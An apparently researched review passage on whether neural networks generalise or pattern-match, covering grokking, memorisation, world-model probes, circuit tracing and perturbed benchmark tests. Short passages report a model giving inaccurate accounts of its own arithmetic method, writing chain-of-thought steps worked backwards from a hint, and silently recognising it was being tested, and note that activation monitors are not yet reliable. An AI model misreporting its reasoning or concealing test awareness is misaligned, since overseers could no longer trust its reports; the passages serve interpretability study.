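In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a loop from 0 to 112, where 0 follows 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 55 comes after 54 or that the task involved addition.

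The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other 70% of pairs. The researchers kept training it on the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Anyone who had stopped early would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported it in 2022.

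### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network got its answers. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

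cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score. For one circle, the score is the cosine of the angle between a + b and c:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

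Here p is the size of the loop, and k is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The score is highest when c = a + b (mod p), because the angle is then zero and the cosine is 1. With k = 1, though, the neighbouring candidates do almost as well. The network therefore adds up waves with several values of k. They all peak at the right answer but mostly disagree elsewhere, as two waves on the twelve-hour clock show:

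| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer scores 0.13 higher than the next-highest answer with one wave, and 1 higher with two. The network with 113 numbers used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

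People can see patterns in a network that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by changing the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five waves from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five waves cut the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly leftover noise. These tests are much better evidence than test accuracy alone, because they show that the network gets its answers from a general procedure.

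The waves also explain the timing. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and hardly used the waves. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the waves to answer those pairs, while test accuracy stayed low. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the waves did, and test accuracy rose sharply. So the rule had been forming for thousands of passes before any test of the network's answers could have revealed it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the rule.

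Grokking doesn't always produce the same procedure. Other networks solve the same task with what researchers call the "Pizza" algorithm, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks, and that the best-supported explanation is a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one.

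A network can also find the rule without memorising the examples first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They expected generalisation to be delayed as soon as a model was big enough to memorise the data, but many such models generalised at once. The delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising becomes faster than finding the rule. Memorising is much faster when a model has spare capacity. By their fitted formula, learning random answers takes about 37 passes if they fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Whether a network first memorises or finds the rule therefore depends on its size and the amount of data, and a larger network can be more likely to memorise.

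Modular addition shows that a network can find a rule, but it is a very favourable case. The task has an exact and compact rule, the network trained on nearly a third of all possible questions, and every number in the test had appeared in training. The network can handle only those 113 numbers.

### Inside or outside the data?

Marcus and Chollet both say that networks only interpolate within the range of their training data. With one input, that range runs from the smallest training value to the largest. With more inputs, it is usually defined as the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

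By this definition, networks hardly ever interpolate. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the hull. A case is outside if it goes beyond the training data in even one direction, and there are a great many directions. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs, each consisting of 3,072 independent numbers. A new photograph has a 99.8% chance of staying within the observed range on any one number, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so on all of them. A theorem they cite implies that, for points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, new points would usually fall inside the hull only after roughly 11 trillion examples.

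In Freeborn's account, Chollet answers that the range that matters is the latent manifold, the curved surface on which natural data lie, rather than the hull. He thinks networks interpolate along this surface. Natural data don't fill the space of possible inputs. Photographs of a head as it turns, for example, form a curve through that space, and averaging two of them gives a double exposure, not a half-turned head. Similarly, if training points lie every 10° around a circle, a new point on the circle at 5° is just outside their hull but directly between two neighbours along the curve.

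Balestriero and colleagues had considered something like this, and showed that even data on a one-dimensional curve can need an enormous number of examples to put new points inside the hull, if the curve winds through many dimensions. They also checked whether a trained network straightens the surface out, so that new cases fall inside the hull of its internal features. With 10 randomly chosen features of an image network, 90% of ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull, but with 30 features, only 1% did. This counts against the idea that networks interpolate in the strict sense after transforming their inputs. It doesn't rule out interpolation in Chollet's looser sense, which includes the new point at 5° even though it is outside the hull.

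Balestriero and colleagues showed that "networks only interpolate" is false if it means staying within the convex hull of the training data, and that being outside the hull does little to predict whether a network will fail. But points outside the hull may still be close to it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test photographs all fall outside the hull and describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Chollet showed that the claim could still be true under another sensible meaning of "interpolation", which refers to the surface the data lie on. His version is hard to test because nobody has an independent map of that surface for language or photographs. If researchers infer where the surface lies from where networks succeed, no result could contradict the claim.

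Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right. The modular-addition network suggests that the contrast between interpolating and following a rule is less useful than it looks. The network works on a curved surface, its circles. It had to construct these circles from data made up of arbitrary tokens, and moving around them is the rule for modular addition.

### How far substitution can go

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines pattern matching as substituting one piece of an input for another when the two have given the same results. Suppose a model learns that the firm Ann worked for in 2010 is based in Leeds, and so is the firm Bob worked for in 2015. If the two firms match in several such facts and never differ, the model can treat "Ann, 2010" and "Bob, 2015" as interchangeable. If it has also learned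 who founded Ann's firm, it can infer who founded Bob's. The paper defines the coverage of the data as the set of inputs a learner can reach through such substitutions.

They trained transformers from scratch on an abstract version of this task, with two steps:

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In the example, f₁ finds the employer from a person and a year, and f₂ answers a question about the employer. The researchers filled in both functions at random, so the models had no arithmetic or other regularity to discover beyond the two-step structure. Accuracy stayed at chance outside the coverage, however long the models trained. Within the coverage, the models learned faster when more shared facts supported a substitution.

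Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. If there are n possible tokens and a substitution needs k shared facts to support it, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 for large k. In experiments it was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as much data. For three steps it was 2.58, which means six times as much data. Making the model about 20 times larger, from 68 million parameters to 1.5 billion, hardly changed the exponent. Writing out the intermediate steps lowered it much more, to 1.76 for three steps.

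The models failed almost completely on tasks where the year affects the answer both directly and through the employer. Suppose the question is now who ran the firm in that same year. Ann in 2010 and Bob in 2015 both worked for Acme, but Acme had different bosses in those years, so the two cases no longer have the same answer. Models trained on tasks of this type formed separate internal representations for Acme in 2010 and Acme in 2015, rather than a single one for Acme. They failed to generalise fully even when the training data included most of the possible combinations, and neither more parameters nor written steps solved the problem. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still had the separate representations.

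These results make the pattern-recognition view precise and testable, and they support it for the tasks studied. It is less clear how far they apply to large language models, because Chang and colleagues deliberately removed every regularity except the one they were studying. They say that learners can go beyond the coverage by using general properties of a function or by reusing the same operation at several steps.

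Modular addition is one task beyond this limit. Replacing a number with any other number on the clock always changes the sum, so no two numbers are interchangeable, and the coverage contains only the training pairs. A learner that relied on substitution alone couldn't reliably answer any new questions. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied answered nearly all of them correctly, so by this definition it was doing something other than pattern matching.

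### How much text do language models store?

Large language models memorise some of their training text word for word. To measure this, researchers give a model the start of a passage and check whether it continues exactly as in the original. But a match may only mean that the continuation was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared passages a model had trained on with similar ones written later. Given 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article, OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.74% of the passages from its training data and 0.04% of the later ones. When it had to reproduce 10 tokens instead, the figures were about 7.5% and 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction.

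Individual texts differ widely from the average. Cooper and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on whole books. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding quotations from older works. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. This threshold is low in absolute terms. A 50-token passage could pass with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, or an average of 38% per token, which is too low for anyone ever to see the model produce it. The share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would almost certainly reproduce within 100,000 attempts was 12.3%.

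Repetition probably explains much of the difference. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a model called Comma correctly continued 0.9% of passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred ten or more times. The second group had only 26 passages, however. All these figures are minimums, since a model may have stored text that a given prompt doesn't bring out.

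A language model doesn't have room to store most of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits. Such a model might train on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 42 trillion bits to store, even at the compressed rate of 2.8 bits per token from the earlier example. The model has room for less than a thousandth of that. Capacity varies with the set-up, and Song and Ye measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in theirs, but no plausible capacity would be enough to store most of the text.

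When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models stored details of individual passages until they ran out of capacity. As the amount of text grew further, they stored less about each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. This rules out the idea that a language model is mainly a store of examples. Chollet's picture of a store of small programs is still compatible with this result, because a program that works on millions of passages takes up far less room than the passages do.

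## What has been found inside trained networks

A network could predict text well by collecting statistics about words, or by forming an internal model that tracks the state or rules of what the text describes. Test scores often don't show which it does, because good enough statistics can produce the same answers. To find out, researchers record the numbers inside the network as it runs, change some of them, and try to follow the calculation from input to output.

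### Probes, interventions and circuit tracing

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from those activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network that receives only lists of chess moves keeps track of where the white king is. They run the network on thousands of games, record its activations and the king's true square after each move, train the probe on most of these records, and test it on the rest.

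A probe can pass this test even if the network has no model of the board. The activations contain information about the moves, and a powerful probe may work out the king's square from those moves itself. Even a network with random weights preserves some of this information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained simple probes to read an Othello board from an untrained network. The probes were wrong about 27% to 29% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing that a square was empty. A trained network may also contain information without using it for its answers.

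Interventions test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In a network that predicts chess moves, researchers change the activations partway through the calculation so that the probe reads the king as standing on a different square, then let the network finish. If the predicted move now suits the king's new square, the network was relying on the information about the king's position.

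Circuit tracing aims to recover the intermediate steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a language model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. They then trace how the component's units influence one another on the way to the answer, and draw these influences as a graph. The graph describes the model with the replacement component, so researchers check it by intervening on the original model.

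### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colour of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't give directly.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was an arbitrary token, and nothing in the data indicated a board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was only 0.02%.

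Simple probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20% on the trained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but never below 25% on an untrained one.

For 1,000 positions from possible games, the researchers then edited the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the board with that square changed. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have stored the right moves for those boards, because the boards could not occur in its training data. The researchers had to repeat the edit in several layers, since later layers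 partly restored the original disc.

This refutes the claim that networks trained to predict sequences never form an internal model. The probe results also had a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues realised. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. If an activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's, so no fixed weighting of that number can give the colour. Simple probes worked when they looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by adding or subtracting a vector. The first simple probes had failed because they looked for the wrong variable, so a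 failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks a model.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, and that the models' board features were very similar.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

A network can nearly always predict a legal move and still have learned very little about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 that continues until the board is full. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is hardly ever full.

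They therefore tested longer sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different positions, it should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. On these tests, an Othello network trained on championship games did much worse than its legal moves suggested, while one trained on random games did well.

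In their best-known test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each ride as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NE E". The models predicted a legal turn nearly every time, and their activations seemed to contain the taxi's current location. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' performance also broke down when the taxi was forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real map.

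In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map in the activations of the most accurate of these models, which had trained on random walks through the city. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vector identified the taxi's intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also recovered 77% of the streets, meaning that when they added the vector for an intersection and gave the model a turn, the vector for the correct next intersection grew most.

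To check whether the model used this map, the researchers changed the taxi's position on it. They took a ride that had reached an intersection one turn from its destination, subtracted that intersection's vector, and added the vector of another intersection one turn from the destination in a different direction. In 200 such cases, the model chose the turn that would have been correct from the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it only 8% of the time when they added a random intersection's vector instead.

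The model also represents the direction of the destination as a circular pattern of activations. Changing this pattern to represent a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way for the next 12 moves, typically to within about 18°. Removing the pattern left the turns legal but made the model much worse at reaching distant destinations.

### How a good map produces bad routes

The vectors for different intersections overlap because the model packs thousands of them into a few hundred dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. A vector and its nearest neighbour are about 48° apart on average, so a signal of 100 for the true intersection also gives its neighbour a reading of 67. The neighbour would read higher than the true intersection only if random interference added more than 33 to its reading. If the true signal falls to 50, the neighbour reads 33, and interference only has to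 add more than 17.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the true signal weakens on unfamiliar rides. Training rides typically began 9 moves from the destination, while the rides used to reconstruct the impossible map began about 32 moves away. Far into a long ride, the signal drops, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may predict a turn that exists there but not at the taxi's actual position. Only 8.5% of these rides included an illegal turn, but that was enough to ruin the reconstructed map.

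The damage is less than it would be if the model placed intersections at random, because intersections that allow the same turns usually have similar vectors. When the model mistakes one for another, it often still makes a legal turn, and it can then recover its position from earlier points in the ride.

When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share of rides with forced detours that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Errors in the model's tracking of its position therefore account for most of the illegal turns on ordinary rides but only some of the failures on rides with detours.

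The criticism by Vafa and colleagues also fits the other models much better. Two of them had trained on the shortest routes between places, with or without small variations, and Beckmann and colleagues found little sign of a map in either:

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with variations | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
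| Next intersection recovered correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Rides with no illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Destination reached despite forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The last two models were the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from the data. Taxi routes that are always short seldom show what happens after a wrong turn, and a model can predict the next move without learning much about the streets the taxi avoids, whereas random walks cover those streets too. The shortest routes have the same weakness as photographs in which every cow stands on grass, because a network can do well on them by learning little more than a shortcut.

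Lepori and others (2026), cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form a representation of something in the prompt but sometimes fail to use it when the task requires it.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict something well and have learned a different set of regularities from the ones a scientist would want. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and two colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict them accurately, then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law, that force is

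F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that had already worked out something like this law should have needed few examples. Instead, its forces were wrong, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense. With a different sample of solar systems, the best formula was a different one. Vafa and co-authors suggest that the network had learned a set of narrow rules for predicting orbits that didn't carry over to forces.

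The result is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not automatically uncover the deepest law behind the data, but weaker evidence that the network had no internal model. Kepler predicted orbits with ellipses and without a law of force, and a network that had learned his ellipses would also have had trouble with this test. The test measures how a network applies what it has learned to a new task, while probes and interventions measure what it uses on the original task.

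The same study found that sequence models tend to group situations that allow the same next moves, which Vafa and co-authors regarded as a sign of shallow learning. The taxi model does this too, but it also distinguishes nearly all the individual intersections. Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller model as it trained on random walks. Their results suggest that it first grouped intersections by which turns they allowed and later learned to tell them apart. So this kind of grouping may be a stage on the way to a more detailed model, though a network that stopped at that stage would have only a shallow one.

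### Dallas, a rabbit and a rhyme

Games and street maps are small worlds with exact rules, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial language model trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applied circuit tracing to this model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the trace showed two steps rather than a memorised answer: activity for the fact that Dallas is in Texas, followed by activity for the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

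Chang and colleagues' models had to learn the same kind of two-step structure from scratch, and often failed to form one shared representation of the middle step. In this experiment, the middle step was shared well enough that when the researchers substituted another state, the model gave that state's capital. The experiment doesn't show how often the model combines facts this way instead of recalling an answer directly.

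Anthropic's researchers also studied how the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line described a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Before the second line began, the model already had activity for "rabbit", and it wrote a line that led up to that word. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

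This is good evidence that a model trained on next-token prediction can look further ahead, although people often infer that it can't because it outputs one word at a time. In training, a network can better predict the words leading up to a rhyme if it has already worked out what the rhyme is likely to be. But the plan covered only one line, so it doesn't establish that the model could plan an argument or a novel.

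Other traces suggested that the model's concepts are partly independent of particular words. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and the model translated the idea of largeness into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Separate stores of English, French and Chinese patterns would not explain this overlap.

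These internal features can also cause errors. Anthropic found that the model declines by default to answer questions about a person, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. The model declined to answer a question about an unknown person, "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it claimed quite consistently that he played chess. The same error sometimes happens without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

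### How language models add

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model gets the exact answer without carrying a digit from one column to the next.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition in its activations without such a guide. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence for either side, because the model may have used a different method, which could be better or worse than the one it describes.

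The same caution applies to chain of thought. For an easy square root, the traces contained the intermediate step the model had written down. For the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no evidence of it in the traces. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

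*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that language models do arithmetic without a general method. The researchers studied several language models and found that a fairly small set of neurons did most of the computation. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers that went with that pattern. No single neuron had to identify the answer, because enough of them together favoured the right one. The researchers called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy from early in training.

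For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour answers in the nineties, another odd answers, and a third multiples of 5. Only 95 gets support from all three. If the neuron for the nineties fails to respond, 85 and 95 are tied, and the model may be wrong by ten. Unlike the school method, which works for numbers of any length, a collection of range detectors works only over the ranges that training has covered.

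The two studies agree more than their descriptions suggest. Claude's rough range and last digit are also heuristics, and its method works because it combines them. A network that uses many narrow parts can still follow a general rule, as in the modular-addition network, where the waves together formed one procedure for every number on the clock. The language models' neurons cover ordinary arithmetic more patchily, which fits Freeborn's idea that networks understand things in fragments.

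The pattern-recognition view is right that these models don't learn the arithmetic procedure people are taught. But that doesn't mean they must be looking up answers, because their heuristics also work for many sums that weren't in their training data.

### How much remains unexplained

Researchers have explained only a small part of what goes on inside large models. Circuit tracing gave its developers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Anthropic adds that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. In 2025, understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, but modern models write thousands of words of reasoning about a single problem. In July 2026,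 Keller and Eisenmann still thought that explanation methods were far from accounting for all of a language model's behaviour.

Single neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which has long made networks hard to understand. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers blamed superposition and began training additional networks to separate the concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a mistake. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the old image network were easy to interpret, but Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of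 parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of language models, whose neurons they call predictable and possible to describe concisely.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author is John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a single fact usually required changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

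If these results hold up, the parts of a network are much easier to interpret than researchers believed a few years ago. But describing every part does not explain how the parts work together. Someone could know what each neuron in the arithmetic studies responds to and still not know whether the neurons together give the right answer for a new pair of numbers. The difficulty is much greater with a model that writes a long proof.

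Another approach translates a model's activations directly into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested, and other methods supported this. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable.

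Two leading teams have stepped back from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises safety research that could be useful within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

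Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Because that reasoning doesn't appear in the model's text, researchers have to look for it in the activations.

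## How models respond when familiar problems are altered

Researchers can follow little of what happens inside a large model, so many tests of the pattern-recognition view rely on the model's answers alone. To find out whether a model's skill depends on familiar wording, researchers change a problem in a way that shouldn't matter and check whether the model still solves it.

### Shortcuts and adversarial images

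Researchers learned to be suspicious of high scores from image networks because the networks often learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training distribution for the wrong reason, like "grass means cow". In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and found that they often did worse on X-rays from a new hospital. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital was a useful clue, but only for X-rays from the hospitals in the training data.

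Adversarial images are pictures that someone has altered on purpose to fool a network, usually too slightly for people to notice. Training uses a gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls, and an attacker uses the same kind of gradient to change the pixels instead, so that the loss rises. Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large one. Suppose a neuron adds up 150,000 inputs with weights of about 0.01 in size. Shifting every input by 0.005, up or down to match the sign of its weight, moves the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5. In the best-known example, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda, but labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

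These changes can be meaningful. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. The new network was fairly accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the changes contained real information about what cats and trucks look like, but of a kind people don't use.

### New names and numbers in school maths

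Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to language models in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each template and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also wrote longer versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

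| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (tuned) | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

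Changing the names and numbers had only a small effect, and almost none on the best models. Still, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this might be because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Other researchers objected that 100 questions is a small sample, and that a statistical test that accounts for this finds no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

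The longer versions are harder for anyone, so a lower score on them is weak evidence. The irrelevant details are better evidence. They lowered the score of every model in the table by at least 15 percentage points, and giving the models eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting detail helped some but not others. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. This seems a fair description of Phi-3-mini, but it fits o1-preview less well, since that model handled the extra conditions and ignored most of the distractions. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the changes already affected the stronger ones much less.

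### Alice's brother

A much simpler question produced larger swings in accuracy. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and must say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is a sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked this with four pairs of small numbers, at least 30 times for each combination of model, numbers and instructions. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. It averaged 48% correct, compared with 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 59% for GPT-4o. Most other models of that generation were below 40%.

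Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They described the same family but asked "How many girls are there in total?", which has the same answer, M + 1. Models that had failed on the question about Alice's brother did well on this one with every pair of numbers. They could add, follow the description and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably take the brother's point of view, and their success depended on numbers that shouldn't have mattered. This is stronger evidence for the pattern-recognition view than the small drops on school maths, although the researchers acknowledge that their problems aren't very diverse.

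Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice problem became public. It solved the original almost perfectly, and did as well when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy collapsed on a new version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the original problem was in its training data. To see how that would affect results, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original, and its scores followed the same pattern.

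Models trained to reason at length did better on average, but their accuracy still varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% on the friends version and two harder ones, and their accuracy varied only a little, though the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had been trained on similar problems.

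That uncertainty now affects every test in this section. The newest models in the Alice study date from 2025, and the question and much discussion of it have been on the web since 2024. If a current model gets it right, it may have learned to take the brother's point of view or just learned the answer to this particular question. We can tell which only by testing it on new problems with the same structure.

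### "None of the other answers"

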